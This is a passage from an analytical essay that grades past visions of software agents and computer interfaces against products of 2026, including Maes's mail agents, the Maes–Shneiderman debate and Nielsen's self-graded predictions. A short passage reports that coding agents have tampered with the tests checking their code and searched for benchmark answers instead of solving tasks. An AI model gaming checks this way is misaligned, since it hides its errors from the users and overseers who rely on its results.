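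Older equipment is another obstacle, because people keep a thermostat far longer than a phone. Parks Associates noted that the manufacturer TP-Link had added Matter to some existing devices by updating their software. But so many products don't support the standard that Parks Associates expects it to be years before people can control everything from one place. Matter also covers only how devices communicate, not what they should do when someone falls asleep.

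Language models have helped more with the seventh challenge, at least when people make a request. Owners of older assistants had to learn the names of their devices and use fairly fixed phrases. Amazon's Alexa+, an assistant built on language models, matches an ordinary sentence to the right function. *Amazon baut Alexa+ für Smarthome und Buchungen aus* (2026), an article on the German site ifun.de, gives Amazon's example of a washing machine that chooses a programme after its owner describes the clothes. Amazon also reports that people control their homes more often with Alexa+ than with the old Alexa, but this is a company's claim about its own product, and early users may be unusually keen.

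Alexa+ has also begun to do some of what Maria's and Carmen's agents did. *Alexa+ just quietly became way more useful* (Mehrotra, 2026) describes a wallet for paying for bookings by voice, and *Your Echo smart speaker can now book your holiday* (Wilmot, 2026) reports a partnership for booking travel. But speech hasn't replaced screens, even in Amazon's own products. *Alexa's new Home Map could transform how you control your smart home* (Wilmot, 2026) describes a map for controlling devices of different brands from a smart display or tablet.

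Edwards and Grinter thought designers should start with functions that need little guessing and abandon any that would need an all-knowing machine. They wanted people to know what would trigger an action, how the system would detect it and how to override it, as they do with an ordinary thermostat. A spoken request meets the first two conditions because the person triggers the action by asking. Amazon now also wants Alexa+ to recognise recurring routines, which brings back the problem of guessing from sensors and habits. A language model also can't satisfy both members of a couple who want different temperatures, even if it interprets both requests correctly.

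## Did software agents take over the work they were meant to?

When Alexa+ books a holiday, it does a job Apple and Maes expected intelligent software to take over much sooner. Their visions are therefore a good test of the suspicion about machine agency, which is how much a system decides and does without step-by-step instructions. By the dates Apple and Maes gave, people could hand over very little of this work to software. In 2026 they can hand over much of it, but they still have to check the results.

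### Apple's butler

Phil, the butler in the film Knowledge Navigator, reads out messages and interrupts the professor's research when a colleague calls. When the professor wants an article from about five years earlier, Phil finds one from 2006, which sets the story in about 2011. The film opens with the words "In the year 2010", according to *Knowledge Navigator (1987/88)*, an article on a site about Apple's history. *IxD Blast from the Past 5 Knowledge Navigator* praises Phil for picking up context quickly and letting the professor interrupt him, but admits that this is hard to do.

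By 2011 a professor could have made the video call and found the article himself with a search engine, but he couldn't have discussed deforestation with his computer or left it to judge which callers mattered. In 2026 a chatbot can find, compare and discuss research in ordinary speech, so most of Phil's work on the lecture is a hit, but more than ten years late. Call screening is still a partial hit, as in Dimitrios's story.

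Apple's engineers weren't planning to build Phil. Bud Colligan, whose marketing group paid for the film, wrote in Dubberly Design Office's *How the Knowledge Navigator video came about* that it "had nothing to do with our product strategy". Reporters hailed the film as Apple's new vision only after Sculley showed it again at the Macworld trade fair in January 1988. According to Dubberly Design Office, Alan Kay, the computer scientist whose ideas influenced the film, thought the main question was whether people wanted to use technology this way, not whether it was probable. So the film is weak evidence of what Apple's engineers expected, although Sculley did give a rough date for the machine.

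Maes didn't think such a butler was close either. She and her colleague Robyn Kozierok were building something much narrower, and in 1993 they wrote in *Learning Interface Agents* that the available techniques were far from producing the human-like conversations in videos by Apple and other companies.

### How Maes's agents learned

An agent needs to know a lot about its user, and Maes and Kozierok saw problems with both usual ways of supplying that knowledge. Users could write rules for the agent, but they would have to notice when a rule would help, express it in an abstract language and keep it up to date. Engineers could enter the knowledge, but this took a huge amount of work, and most of the knowledge could not be reused in the next application. Maes and Kozierok wanted the agent to start with almost no knowledge and learn by watching one person. They expected this to work only if the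 person's behaviour was repetitive and differed from other people's.

Their mail agent stored a description of each message, such as the sender, the recipients and words in the subject line, and what the user did with it. When a new message arrived, the agent calculated its distance from every stored message by adding up the differences between their features. A feature counted for more if it had predicted the user's past actions well. For example, if the user always filed messages from one sender in the same folder, the sender got a large weight.

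The agent then looked at the closest few stored messages, say *N* = 5. Each possible action got a score, the sum of 1/distance over the messages that the user had treated that way, and the agent predicted the action with the highest score. It also calculated how confident it was:

confidence = (1 − (*d*/*n*) ÷ (*e*/*m*)) × (*n* + *m*)/*N*

Here *d* is the distance to the closest message with the predicted action, and *n* is the number of nearby messages with that action. The variables *e* and *m* are the same quantities for messages with any other action. Confidence is high when the supporting messages are close and numerous. The last factor lowers confidence when the agent has seen few similar messages.

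Suppose a message arrives from a mailing list, and the five closest stored messages are at distances 0.25, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. The user filed the first four and deleted the last. Filing scores 4 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 9 and deleting scores 1, so the agent predicts filing. Its confidence is (1 − (0.25/4) ÷ (1/1)) × 5/5, or about 0.94.

For a second message, the closest example is at distance 0.5 and the other four are at distance 1. The user filed the closest one and two of the others, and deleted the other two. Filing again scores higher, 4 to 2, but the confidence is only 1 − (0.5/3) ÷ (1/2), or about 0.67.

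The user set two thresholds for each action. Above the "tell-me" threshold the agent made a suggestion, and above the higher "do-it" threshold it acted without asking. With thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, it would file the first message by itself and offer to file the second. A cautious user could set a higher "do-it" threshold for deleting, which is harder to undo. The agent could explain a choice by showing similar past cases, and it learned from its mistakes by storing what the user did instead.

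Maes and Kozierok tested seven calendar agents, which worked in the same way, on several months' worth of invitations and scheduling problems. All seven learned to make mostly correct predictions. They were also confident in most of their correct predictions and unsure about almost all of the wrong ones. Without that difference, the confidence thresholds would be useless. But the users were simulated. Maes and Kozierok expected real people's inconsistencies to slow the learning down, and had only just started testing the calendar agent in their own office. The tests showed that the method could learn regular habits, but didn't show whether it would save anyone time.

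Kautz, Selman and colleagues (1994) tested agents on real office work at Bell Labs. They built a set of agents to schedule a visitor's day and used the trial to identify what agents would need before people could deploy them.

In 1995, Maes acknowledged that agents weren't very intelligent yet and that the useful ones each had a single area of expertise, but she believed that delegation would prevail (MIT News). That year, she also expected her mail agent to become a product "in the next two years" (Elon University).

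In 1997, the date Maes had forecast, people who wanted their email sorted automatically mostly wrote the rules by hand, which she had hoped they wouldn't have to do. Spam filters that learn from examples spread in the early 2000s, and in 2010 Gmail began to learn which messages each user considered important, so even the narrow version of her forecast was about thirteen years late for most people.

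### Delegation against control

Maes and Shneiderman debated software agents at two user interface conferences in early 1997. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from the debates.

Maes argued that researchers had invented direct manipulation for a world that was disappearing. Twenty years earlier, every file on a computer was where its user had put it. By 1997 the screen gave access to a network that changed constantly and had no structure, and many users couldn't program a video recorder. As their tasks multiplied, they would have to delegate, as overloaded professors delegate to students. Better interfaces wouldn't remove this need, she said, just as a perfect interface for repairing her car's engine wouldn't make her want to repair it.

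Shneiderman wanted people to understand what they saw, predict what the computer would do and take responsibility for the result. He showed a chart of 4,700 young offenders' cases with some strange lines, which came from a drug raid after which one county had brought in many people on the same day. He doubted that anyone could program an agent in advance to look for such a thing, whereas a person sees it in a tenth of a second. The conference's press release, CHI 97 (1997), summed up his side as the view that most people want control and a sense of accomplishment.

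In *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces*, Shneiderman also claimed that even occasional surprises put people off trusting a system, and gave the example of pilots who switch off automatic systems. He listed human-like machines that had failed, including talking cars, bank terminals and Microsoft's Bob, a program with cartoon helpers. He proposed control panels instead. Cruise control, for instance, works automatically, but the driver decides exactly what it should do.

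Maes mostly answered by limiting her claim. She said that Shneiderman's users were professionals with well-organised data, while hers were untrained people on the web. She had also picked tasks in which mistakes did little harm, such as recommending news, where an error might mean a dull article. In the 1995 interview she had said that agents would always make mistakes and that people should decide how much freedom to give an agent based on how serious an error would be (Elon University).

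By the end of their debate, Maes and Shneiderman agreed on much. Maes accepted that users must be able to understand and overrule an agent, and that agents need a good interface alongside them. Shneiderman accepted that a program could adapt in ways the user didn't see, if what the user did see stayed predictable.

| Forecast | 2000 | 2015 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maes: people will delegate many tasks to agents | Miss | Partial, mostly filters and recommendations | Partial, many tasks but with checking |
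| Maes: her mail agent will be a product by 1997 | Miss | Partial, mail sorted by importance | Hit for the function, long after the date |
| Shneiderman: recommendations based on similar users will matter in many fields | Hit | Hit | Hit |
| Shneiderman: speech will not be a generally usable tool | Hit | Mostly a hit | Partial |
| Shneiderman: human-like assistants are not the future | Hit | Hit | Doubtful |
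| Shneiderman: screens should show thousands of items at once | Miss | Partial, in maps and analysts' tools | Partial |

In 2000 or 2015, Shneiderman would have seemed to have won the debate, but in 2026 the result is less clear. He based his doubts about speech and human-like assistants on the systems of his time, and their replacements are much better. Maes was right that nobody could chart the whole web on a screen, but for many years people coped by typing words into a search engine, delegating the ranking of pages and doing the rest themselves.

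### When delegating is worth it

Neither of them put the disagreement into numbers, but it depends largely on a simple comparison. Delegating a task saves time if

*c* + *p* × *r* < *t*

where *t* is the time it takes to do the task oneself, *c* is the time spent instructing the agent and checking its work, *p* is the chance of a mistake and *r* is the time needed to repair one.

Suppose filing a message by hand takes three seconds. If an agent misfiles one message in ten, and finding and refiling it takes a minute, fixing the mistakes takes an average of six seconds per message, so the user would be better off filing by hand. Now suppose planning a trip by hand takes three hours. If instructing the agent and checking its plan takes twenty minutes, and one plan in five needs another hour of repairs, the user spends an average of 32 minutes and saves about two and a half hours.

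Maes's strategy had a weakness, because tasks in which mistakes do little harm are often so quick that an agent can't save much time on them. The exceptions are tasks that people wouldn't otherwise do at all. Maes never had time to read newsgroups, so any good article her agent found was a gain. Shneiderman was thinking of cockpits and control rooms, where *r* can be so large that even a very small *p* is too high.

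### Attempts before language models

General Magic, a company founded by people from Apple, tried to build a market for agents. In its Telescript language, an agent was a small program that left the user's handheld device, travelled across a network to a "Place", did its work there and came back with the results. Sony and Motorola sold devices that used it from 1994. But the only Place the agents could go was a service run by AT&T, where they had almost nothing to deal with because they could use only the software that AT&T had installed. The devices sent data at 2,400 bits per second, so a 10-kilobyte agent needed more than half a minute to leave the device. None of the devices sold well, and AT&T gave up the service in 1996.

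By contrast, Microsoft's Office Assistant, an animated paperclip in Office 97, had full access to the program it was meant to help with but could infer very little about the person using it. When someone typed "Dear", it offered help writing a letter, and it kept offering after the person declined. Maes's agents would have handled this better, since they would have counted each refusal as an example against making the offer. The interruptions also took time and attention, often to offer help the user didn't need. Microsoft turned the Assistant off by default in 2001 and later removed it.

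Apple built Siri into the iPhone in October 2011, almost exactly when Phil, the software agent in Apple's 1987 Knowledge Navigator video, was supposed to be in use. Siri could set an alarm, send a message or report the weather because programmers had prepared for those requests. It couldn't do a job whose steps nobody had foreseen. Amazon's Alexa, released in 2014, had the same limitation. Outside companies added thousands of functions to it, but owners had to know that a function existed and what to call it. Siri and Alexa mainly replaced button presses with spoken commands, such as a request for a song.

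Narrower agents did well under other names. Maes was a founder of Firefly, which recommended films and music in much the same way as HOMR, and Microsoft bought it in 1998. Shneiderman liked the site but couldn't find the word "agent" on it. Online shops soon made such recommendations routine. Maes's group at MIT also built Kasbah, a marketplace where a seller could tell an agent to ask $12 for a CD and go no lower than $9 over two months. The group had tested it with 200 people by 1997. The auction site eBay offers buyers a simpler version, which raises their bid automatically up to a limit they choose. In the 1990s, Apple's researchers developed software that automatically recognised phone numbers and addresses in a document but let the user choose what to do with them, as phones still do.

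In all these cases a mistake does little harm and the user doesn't have to supervise. The recommendation systems also learned from thousands of people at once, so they didn't need weeks of data on one person's habits.

### Agents in 2026

The newest products come much closer to what Maes described. In 1997 she said that agents differ from other software because they know their user, take the initiative, keep running while the user does something else and adapt as the user's interests change. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) presents Muse as a personal agent that proactively helps people meet their goals. According to *Meta Bets Its Future on Muse as Zuckerberg Pitches Personal Superintelligence* (2026), it can fill out forms, make reservations and pay bills for people who connect it to their e-mail, bank and other accounts.

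OpenAI launched a rival called Dots in September 2026. A Dot can schedule meetings and make travel arrangements, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. OpenAI draws Dots as fuzzy characters that their owners can name, the kind of human-like touch that Shneiderman opposed. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, reported that each Dot has its own computer and browser in the cloud and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. The browser largely solves General Magic's problem, because the agent can use websites made for people and doesn't need a special Place. Dots also ask for approval before sensitive actions, much as Maes's agents did when their confidence fell between the two thresholds. But the user has to give such an agent access to a lot of private information, including e-mail, logins and calendars, according to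 Parvez (2026) in *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*.

People have signed up for software agents quickly, but it is hard to know how much work they delegate to them. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Muse accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). That is under 3% of the two countries' population, and some who opened a free account may not trust the agent with tasks such as paying bills.

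Cost held Dots back at first. Individuals could get them only on a plan that cost $100 a month, partly because Dots needed so much computing power. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that OpenAI opened them on 2 December to subscribers who pay $20. OpenAI had begun sending easier tasks to cheaper models, and its newer GPT-6.2 Sol costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks.

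The evidence on reliability is mixed. OpenAI's *LifeVal* tests agents on 169 everyday tasks, such as finding childcare and dealing with government paperwork. GPT-5.2 scored 49.3% and GPT-6 Astra 80.6%, according to *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크* (2026), a post on a Korean programmers' forum. The post also notes that OpenAI published neither the full list of tasks nor the grading method, so nobody else can reproduce the scores or compare another company's agent. An average score of 81% could mean that the agent does most tasks perfectly and fails some completely, or that it gets nearly all of them slightly wrong. The second would be much more tiresome for users, who would have to find a mistake in almost every result.

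Agents fall further short on harder professional work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of multi-hour research tasks but failed 75% of one kind of complex coding task. These tasks are harder than rebooking a flight, so the results probably understate how well agents do a butler's job.

An agent that cheats is worse for its user than one that openly fails. Coding agents have sometimes tampered with the tests that check their code, and researchers have caught agents searching online for the benchmark instead of solving the task.

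Cheating also undermines Maes's method of controlling agents. Her thresholds worked because the agents had low confidence when they were wrong. If an agent presents a bad result as a good one, users have to find its errors before they can decide how much freedom to give it based on how serious those errors are. Shneiderman complained in the 1990s that people who promoted agents rarely gave users a way to monitor them, and this complaint has held up better than his doubts about speech.

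### Wrong about the function, or only about the date?

Maes and Apple's film-makers were mostly right about what agents would do. People do want to hand over mail, meetings and research, and software can now do a large part of each. But they were wrong about the dates, by more than ten years, and about the mechanism. Maes expected an agent to learn nearly everything from one person. The agents of 2026 run on language models already trained on the writing of a vast number of people. That training covers what a meeting or an invoice is, and the user's own accounts supply the details. Maes was right that acquiring knowledge was the main obstacle, but neither she nor the engineers she criticised had a method that could overcome it.

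"Partial" seems the fairer grade for function, since checking an agent's work on a long task usually takes less time than doing the task. A stricter grader might still call it another miss. Maes hoped agents would make people feel more comfortable with the overload of information, but someone who has to read an agent's work, approve its purchases and look for mistakes has swapped some of the old work for supervision.

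The error doesn't run through all nine visions.

| Vision | What machines would do by themselves | Did it overrate machine agency? |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Navigator | Converse, judge calls, find research | Yes, mainly on date |
| Ubiquitous computing (Weiser) | Make small inferences, as from badges | Little |
| Noncommand interfaces (Nielsen) | Infer what the user wants | Partly, though he doubted a full system within ten years |
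| "You Will" | Little, since the examples are mainly about communication | No |
| Software agents (Maes) | Handle mail, meetings and purchases | Yes, on date and mechanism |
| Starfire | Find later articles that link to an earlier one | Little |
| Anti-Mac (Gentner and Nielsen) | Share control with an expert | Partly, since the "near future" took decades |
| Ambient intelligence (Ducatel and colleagues) | Run rooms and answer calls in the owner's voice | Yes, on date and partly on function |
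| *Being Human* (Harper and colleagues) | Nothing specific | No |

The error is clear in three visions and arguable in two more. Starfire avoided it because its agent had a narrow job. By 2004, when the film is set, a researcher could look up which later articles had cited an earlier one, though she had to request the information.

Weiser is the main counter-example, because his vision needed no breakthrough in artificial intelligence. His forecast failed in other ways, but he could hardly have overestimated how much machines would do on their own. He may even have underestimated it, since Sal, a character in his scenario, has to search for Mary using precise conditions that an assistant would no longer need.

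## Which predicted ways of operating a computer won?

Sal's search for Mary is a command because Sal has to tell the computer exactly what to look for. In a 1993 paper, Nielsen predicted that people would largely stop giving computers commands. Gentner and Nielsen (1996) outlined an interface based on language. Nielsen graded both papers in 2026.

Nielsen took 12 predictions from the 1993 paper's table and 11 from the 1996 paper's, and scored each from 0 to 100%. The 1993 predictions averaged 71.25% and the 1996 ones 70.9%. He wondered whether the averages were so close because the vision was unusually coherent or because his grading was suspiciously consistent.

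| Prediction | Year | Nielsen's score | A stricter score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The computer interprets what the user wants | 1993 | 100% | 50% |
| User and computer stop taking turns | 1993 | 60% | 25% |
| Users program by demonstration and with pictures | 1993 | 50% | 50% |
| Software comes as plug-in modules | 1993 | 50% | 50% |
| Users describe things as well as pointing at them | 1996 | 95% | 70% |
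| User and computer share control | 1996 | 90% | 90% |
| Varied designs replace consistent ones | 1996 | 50% | 50% |
| Users will be experts | 1996 | 25% | 0% |

Predictions that people would operate computers with language did so well because people now type what they want into a box. In 1996 Gentner and Nielsen gave the example "Notify me if there is a new message from Emily", which is an ordinary request in 2026. They hoped only for a "pidgin language for computers", like the language of text adventure games, which accepted synonyms and tolerated some errors. They correctly predicted the function but underestimated how much language computers would be able to handle.

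Shared control scored 90% because people can now delegate a series of steps to an agent. Agents still ask for approval, which is consistent with the prediction because Gentner and Nielsen wrote that users would need to set the balance of control and find out what their agents had been doing.

The prediction that interfaces would move away from turn-taking did worse. A chatbot's user types, waits and reads the answer, and Nielsen called this the most rigidly turn-based design since the teletype. He still gave the prediction 60% because coding agents work while their users do something else, and some voice assistants allow interruptions.

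In 1993, Nielsen predicted end-user programming and illustrated it with BITPICT, a language in which the user drew what a patch of the screen looked like before and after a change. Three of these before-and-after rules made a steam train move and puff smoke. People who can't write code do now make programs, but by describing them in English. Nielsen gave his prediction half credit because it was right about the function but wrong about the form.

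Nielsen gave his lowest score to the prediction about expert users. He and Gentner had expected people who grew up with computers to demand more powerful interfaces, even if these were hard to learn. Nielsen now thinks the opposite happened, and cites a study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond of 5,172 customer-support workers. An AI assistant raised the workers' productivity by 15% on average and by about 30% for the newest and least skilled, but the most experienced gained little. The study measures who benefits from advice in a job they already do, which isn't quite the same as who can operate a computer. Still, it's hard to find any popular interface that takes years to learn.

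### How much would a stricter grader take off?

One clear strength of Nielsen's method is that he graded every row of the tables and published every score. He also acknowledged the conflict of interest in grading his own predictions.

The perfect score is hard to reconcile with Nielsen's *AI Is First New UI Paradigm in 60 Years* (2023). In 2026 he wrote that noncommand interfaces had arrived in 2023, but in 2023 he argued that ChatGPT and similar tools fell short of the noncommand systems he had described in 1993, because their users still have to say what they want. A true noncommand system responds to something the user would do anyway, like a car that unlocks when its owner pulls the door handle.

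His earlier definition fits the 1993 paper better. The paper's examples included a video game whose paddle followed his eyes and *The Little Prince*, a story program that tracked the user's gaze and gave more detail about whatever the user looked at. The closest successors to these are probably phones that unlock when their owners look at them, and feeds that infer people's interests from what they watch. Chatbots interpret vague requests, so the prediction deserves some credit, but 50% seems fairer than 100%.

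The other stricter scores in the table are also debatable. Most people still operate their phones mainly by tapping on things they can see, so 95% for language looks high. Making all four changes lowers the 1993 paper to 770 points (64%), the 1996 paper to 730 (66%), and the combined score from 71% to 65%. Taking 50 points off one of the 23 predictions lowers the average by only about two percentage points. A more lenient grader could raise some scores, for example by judging end-user programming only on function and giving it 100%.

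Penalizing late predictions would change the score far more. Nielsen didn't penalize them, explaining that the delay affects nearly every row. Suppose all 23 predictions would score 71% without a penalty, but only three had come true by 2006. If the other twenty get half credit for being late, the total is (3 × 71 + 20 × 35.5) ÷ 23, or about 40%. If they get nothing, it is about 9%.

Applying such a deadline to the 1993 paper would be harsh, since Nielsen gave 1996 only as a starting date and doubted that a full system would appear within ten years. It is fairer to apply one to the 1996 paper, in which Gentner and Nielsen said they were interested in the near future and conceded only that the full system might not appear "for several years to come". The full system appeared about 27 years later.

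The 23 predictions also overlap. The 1993 table has separate rows for the computer interpreting what its user wants, the user concentrating on the task, and the computer taking over more of the control, but the first leads to the other two. Language models raised many of the scores at once, so the 71% reflects a few large successes more than 23 separate ones. For most of the period, a forecaster who predicted no change would have been more accurate than Nielsen, because he counts clicking a link and tapping an icon as commands, and people did little else with computers until about 2022.

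### The schema fallacy

Nielsen blames much of the delay on what he calls the schema fallacy, the assumption that computers can act intelligently only on information that people have structured for them. In 1993 he thought the main obstacle was a lack of standards for exchanging data. In 1996 he and Gentner wanted descriptions of each document, such as its topic, in a form that different programs could share. To find all the contracts that mention late delivery, such a system would need labels for contracts and for delivery terms, and a person or program would have to add them.

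Language models learn from huge amounts of ordinary text instead. They can turn each document into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that documents about similar things get similar numbers. A program can then find related documents by calculating which lists are closest, without anyone having to agree on the labels first.

Nielsen judges his earlier work slightly too harshly here. Gentner and Nielsen wrote in 1996 that search software could already extract much of the information from a document's text automatically, and Maes's mail agent was also learning from examples at the time. Researchers had the idea of learning from data but lacked the means to do it on a large scale. According to the National Academies' *Information Technology Innovation* (2020), early work on neural networks succeeded later because of new algorithms, new sources of training data and large advances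 in computing power and memory.

Standards are still useful too. A program that understands a request to dim the lights still needs a lamp that accepts its instructions, as the slow progress of the smart home standard Matter shows. Nielsen himself points out that soon after AI systems became capable, the industry adopted the Model Context Protocol, a standard Anthropic released in late 2024 for connecting them to tools and data.

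### How long does it take to get out of the laboratory?

Nielsen also concluded that a new way of operating a computer takes 20 to 30 years to go from a working demonstration to dominance. Engineers demonstrated the mouse in 1968, and it became ubiquitous in the mid-1990s. Researchers built prototypes of conversational interfaces throughout the 1980s, and he dates the success of such interfaces to 2023.

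Bill Buxton, a specialist in input devices who worked at Microsoft, had described the same pattern earlier in *The Long Nose of Innovation* (Buxton, 2008). He cited a report by his colleague Butler Lampson on technologies such as local networks and relational databases. These typically took about 20 years to grow from a first idea into a billion-dollar industry, and 30 years was not unusual. Buxton concluded that any technology that will matter in the next ten years is already at least ten years old.

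*A Brief History of Human-Computer Interaction Technology* (Myers, 1998) gives dates for many of the early systems. The table combines these dates with Buxton's. The dates for wide use are rough, except for the mouse, where Buxton uses the release of Windows 95.

| Technique | Early working system | Early product | Wide use | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 1965 | 1968 or 1981 | 1995 | 30 |
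| Direct manipulation | 1963 | 1981 | About 1995 | About 32 |
| Hypertext | 1965 | 1980s | Late 1990s | Over 30 |
| Touch screen | 1965 | 1983 | About 2012 | About 47 |
| Multi-touch screen | 1982 | 2007 | About 2012 | About 30 |
| Pen gestures | 1964 | 1970s | Not by 2026 | Over 60 |
| Virtual reality headset | 1968 | Late 1980s | Not by 2026 | Over 55 |

The first five rows fit Nielsen's rule fairly well, though touch screens took much longer than 30 years. But the lag depends heavily on where one starts and stops counting. Myers dates the first commercial mouse to 1981, 16 years after its invention, whereas Buxton (2007), in *Multi-Touch Systems that I Have Known and Loved*, mentions a German computer that shipped with one in 1968. For conversation, the lag is 57 years if one starts with ELIZA, a program that held simple typed conversations in 1966, but six years if one starts with the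 transformer, the design behind today's language models, which researchers published in 2017. The six-year lag contradicts Buxton's claim that anything important in the next decade is already ten years old.

The last two rows are a bigger problem for the rule. Nielsen and Buxton took their examples from technologies that succeeded, so their figures measure only how long success took. In 1970, someone applying the rule to headsets would have expected them to become dominant in the 1990s. Nielsen tentatively suggests 2050 for brain-computer interfaces, but that assumes they will succeed at all.

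The accounts aren't very independent, either. Nielsen, Buxton and Myers all use the mouse as an example. Lampson presented his findings to a board of the National Research Council, and the National Academies' 2020 report updates a chart from that board's own series of studies. The National Academies drew a more cautious conclusion than Buxton, finding that the time from research to commercial impact "varies widely" and that it is hard to predict which research will pay off quickly. The lag is a good reason to doubt that a laboratory demonstration will be in wide use in five years, but much weaker evidence that it will be in wide use in thirty.

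### Touch, pens and gestures

Touch won most clearly. Nielsen's 1993 table predicted easily portable computers with cellular modems for "everybody", which describes the phone well, but he didn't foresee that people would operate computers by tapping icons for the next thirty years. British air traffic controllers were already using touch screens in the late 1960s. The University of Toronto had a system that sensed several fingers at once in 1982, and Bell Labs had a fast multi-touch screen by 1984. Apple later bought a small company built on one researcher's doctoral work in the area, and the iPhone made the technology famous in 2007.

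That year Buxton warned that a finger hides what it points at, that handheld touch screens usually need two hands, and that it is hard to take notes with a fingertip. People have tolerated most of these drawbacks, and many use a phone with the thumb of the hand holding it. He was right that the mouse would be hard to replace, since it is still on most desks. Touch spread mainly because phones became common.

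Pens did worse than their promoters hoped. Nielsen expected people to edit documents by drawing proofreaders' marks on them, so that striking out a word would both select and delete it. A researcher at Carnegie Mellon had built an editor like this in 1969. In 2026 people use pens on tablets for drawing and handwritten notes, tasks for which a finger is clumsy, but few edit text that way.

Gestures succeeded on touchscreens but mostly failed in mid-air. In *Beyond the graphical user interface (abstract)*, Shneiderman (1993) forecast that interfaces would be "gestural, colorful, ubiquitous, often auditory, and sometimes virtual". All of this is true in 2026, but he gave no date, and a prediction that something will "sometimes" happen can hardly fail. Hundreds of millions of people pinch and swipe every day, but waving at a screen across the room is still rare.

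### Speech, headsets and objects

Speech is a partial success, since people use smart speakers mostly for short requests. The big change in the 2020s came from typed language, probably partly because speaking to a computer disturbs other people and lets them overhear, and partly because long requests are easier to revise in writing.

In *The Natural Language of Interaction*, Buxton (1990) argued that hopes for computers that understand verbal language were out of proportion, and that systems based on natural non-verbal communication would probably bring greater benefits. This prediction looked very good for over thirty years, since pinching a photo worked well and talking to a phone often didn't, but it looks much weaker in 2026.

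Headsets remain a niche product. In 1993 Nielsen described selecting an object by looking at it and then pressing a button, so that a stray glance wouldn't select anything. Apple's Vision Pro, a headset released in February 2024, works almost the same way, with a pinch of the fingers in place of the button. Nielsen got the mechanism right, but very few people use it. The National Academies wrote in 2020 that virtual and augmented reality were starting to be widely used, which now looks premature.

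*Tangible Bits* (Ishii and Ullmer, 1997) proposed that people should grasp and move digital information by handling everyday objects linked to it. Light, sound, airflow and moving water would convey background information. The paper was very influential among researchers, and the subject has its own annual conference. Holmquist described the concept 25 years later as a vision for getting beyond the desktop computer. People did move beyond the desktop, but to touchscreens. The closest thing to a popular tangible interface is probably a children's speaker that plays a story when a figure is placed on top. An object that represents one thing is easy to understand, but a phone can represent anything and takes up less room.

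### Starfire's desk

The film Starfire put many of these techniques into a single office. According to AskTog's *Starfire*, an annotated script, Tognazzini set the film on 16 November 2004 and used only technology that engineers could already build or that was well under way in laboratories. Julie, an executive, works at a huge curved display. She answers calls by voice, slides a memo up the screen with a sweep of her hand, and copies an object by holding it with her thumb and pulling a duplicate away with her finger. Her colleague Adrian holds his watch to a reader in an airport booth, and the booth's screen becomes his desktop.

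Thirteen days before the date in the film, Tognazzini gave a talk about how its predictions had turned out. According to the abstract of *1992's View of 2004* (2004), the vision of linked media on the internet had come true almost overnight, but truly high-definition displays were as far away as ever.

Bruce Tognazzini, who made Starfire, correctly predicted that people would look things up on the internet, but not how they would do it. In his film, Julie would visit a hospital in a detailed three-dimensional picture to find information about medicine, and a dealership to find out about cars. On the real web, people used links and search boxes. Gentner and Nielsen liked Starfire, but had criticised other interfaces for imitating physical places in this way. In Magic Cap, the software on General Magic's devices, a user who wanted to shop had to go to a drawing of a town.

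Gentner and Nielsen also expected displays to grow to the size of a desk and become as sharp as the eye can see. They calculated that this would take 340 times as many pixels as a two-million-pixel screen, or about 680 million. A 4K monitor has about eight million. Curved monitors more than four feet wide are on sale in 2026, but they stand upright behind a keyboard, and few office workers have one.

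The film's smaller machine, a tablet called the SunPad, was a better prediction. Julie steers a camera in San Francisco by moving the tablet around. In his later account, *Starfire*, the film's designer, Tognazzini, claimed the SunPad as a forerunner of the iPad, which is fair, though the iPad came out six years after the year in which the film is set. He also quoted Popular Science's 2009 remark that Microsoft's new film about life in 2019 was almost identical to Starfire, so fifteen years after Starfire's release, much of the future it showed was still expected to be ten years away.

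### Did the easiest techniques win?

Nielsen concludes that every successful generation of interfaces required less skill than the one before. Graphical interfaces beat typed commands, touch beat the mouse, and prompts beat programming. He advises forecasters to predict failure for anything that takes years to learn. The script for Starfire, by contrast, called it unrealistic to expect software that nobody has to learn.

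| Technique | What a beginner has to learn | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Touch | Very little | Main method on phones and tablets |
| Typed requests in ordinary language | Little, for people who write well | Main method for chatbots |
| Speech | Very little | Common for short requests |
| Pen | Little | Drawing and notes |
| Headset with gaze and gestures | Little | Niche |
| Tangible objects | Very little | Mostly toys |
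| Pictures of rooms and towns | Little | Mostly games |
| Pidgin command language | A moderate amount | Rare |
| Graphical programming rules | A moderate amount | Rare |

Seven of these nine techniques are easy to learn, but only two became anyone's main way of operating a computer. The two harder ones both failed, which fits Nielsen's advice, though the sample is very small. Being easy to learn seems to help a technique, but it far from guarantees success. Buxton thought that a single new technology seldom causes a product to succeed. Touch is a good example, since people bought phones for many other reasons.

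Nielsen also concludes that predictions about human needs last better than predictions about hardware. Predictions about language and delegation scored 90% or more, while those about virtual reality and eye tracking scored 50 to 60%. But his lowest score was for a prediction about people, specifically expert users.

That prediction was arguably less wrong than it looks. Gentner and Nielsen compared learning to communicate with computers to the 20 years that children spend mastering their native language. People who type requests to a chatbot did spend years learning to read and write, but at school and for other reasons. Those who found it hard are at a disadvantage with chatbots. In 2023 Nielsen thought half the people in rich countries probably couldn't write well enough to get good results from the chatbots of the time. He also expected future AI systems to keep many of the buttons and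 menus.

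## Did the visions foresee who would pay and who would control the data?

AT&T's "You Will" advertisements showed much of what people now do on their phones. Each one included questions such as "Have you ever sent a fax from the beach?", followed by the answer "You will" and a promise that AT&T would be the company to bring it, but none gave a price.

The table lists grades for 17 of the campaign's predictions as of 2026. "Form" means the device shown in the advertisement. "Provider" gets a partial grade if the service requires a mobile phone contract, since AT&T is one of the companies that sell these contracts. "Date" gets no grade because the campaign set no deadline.

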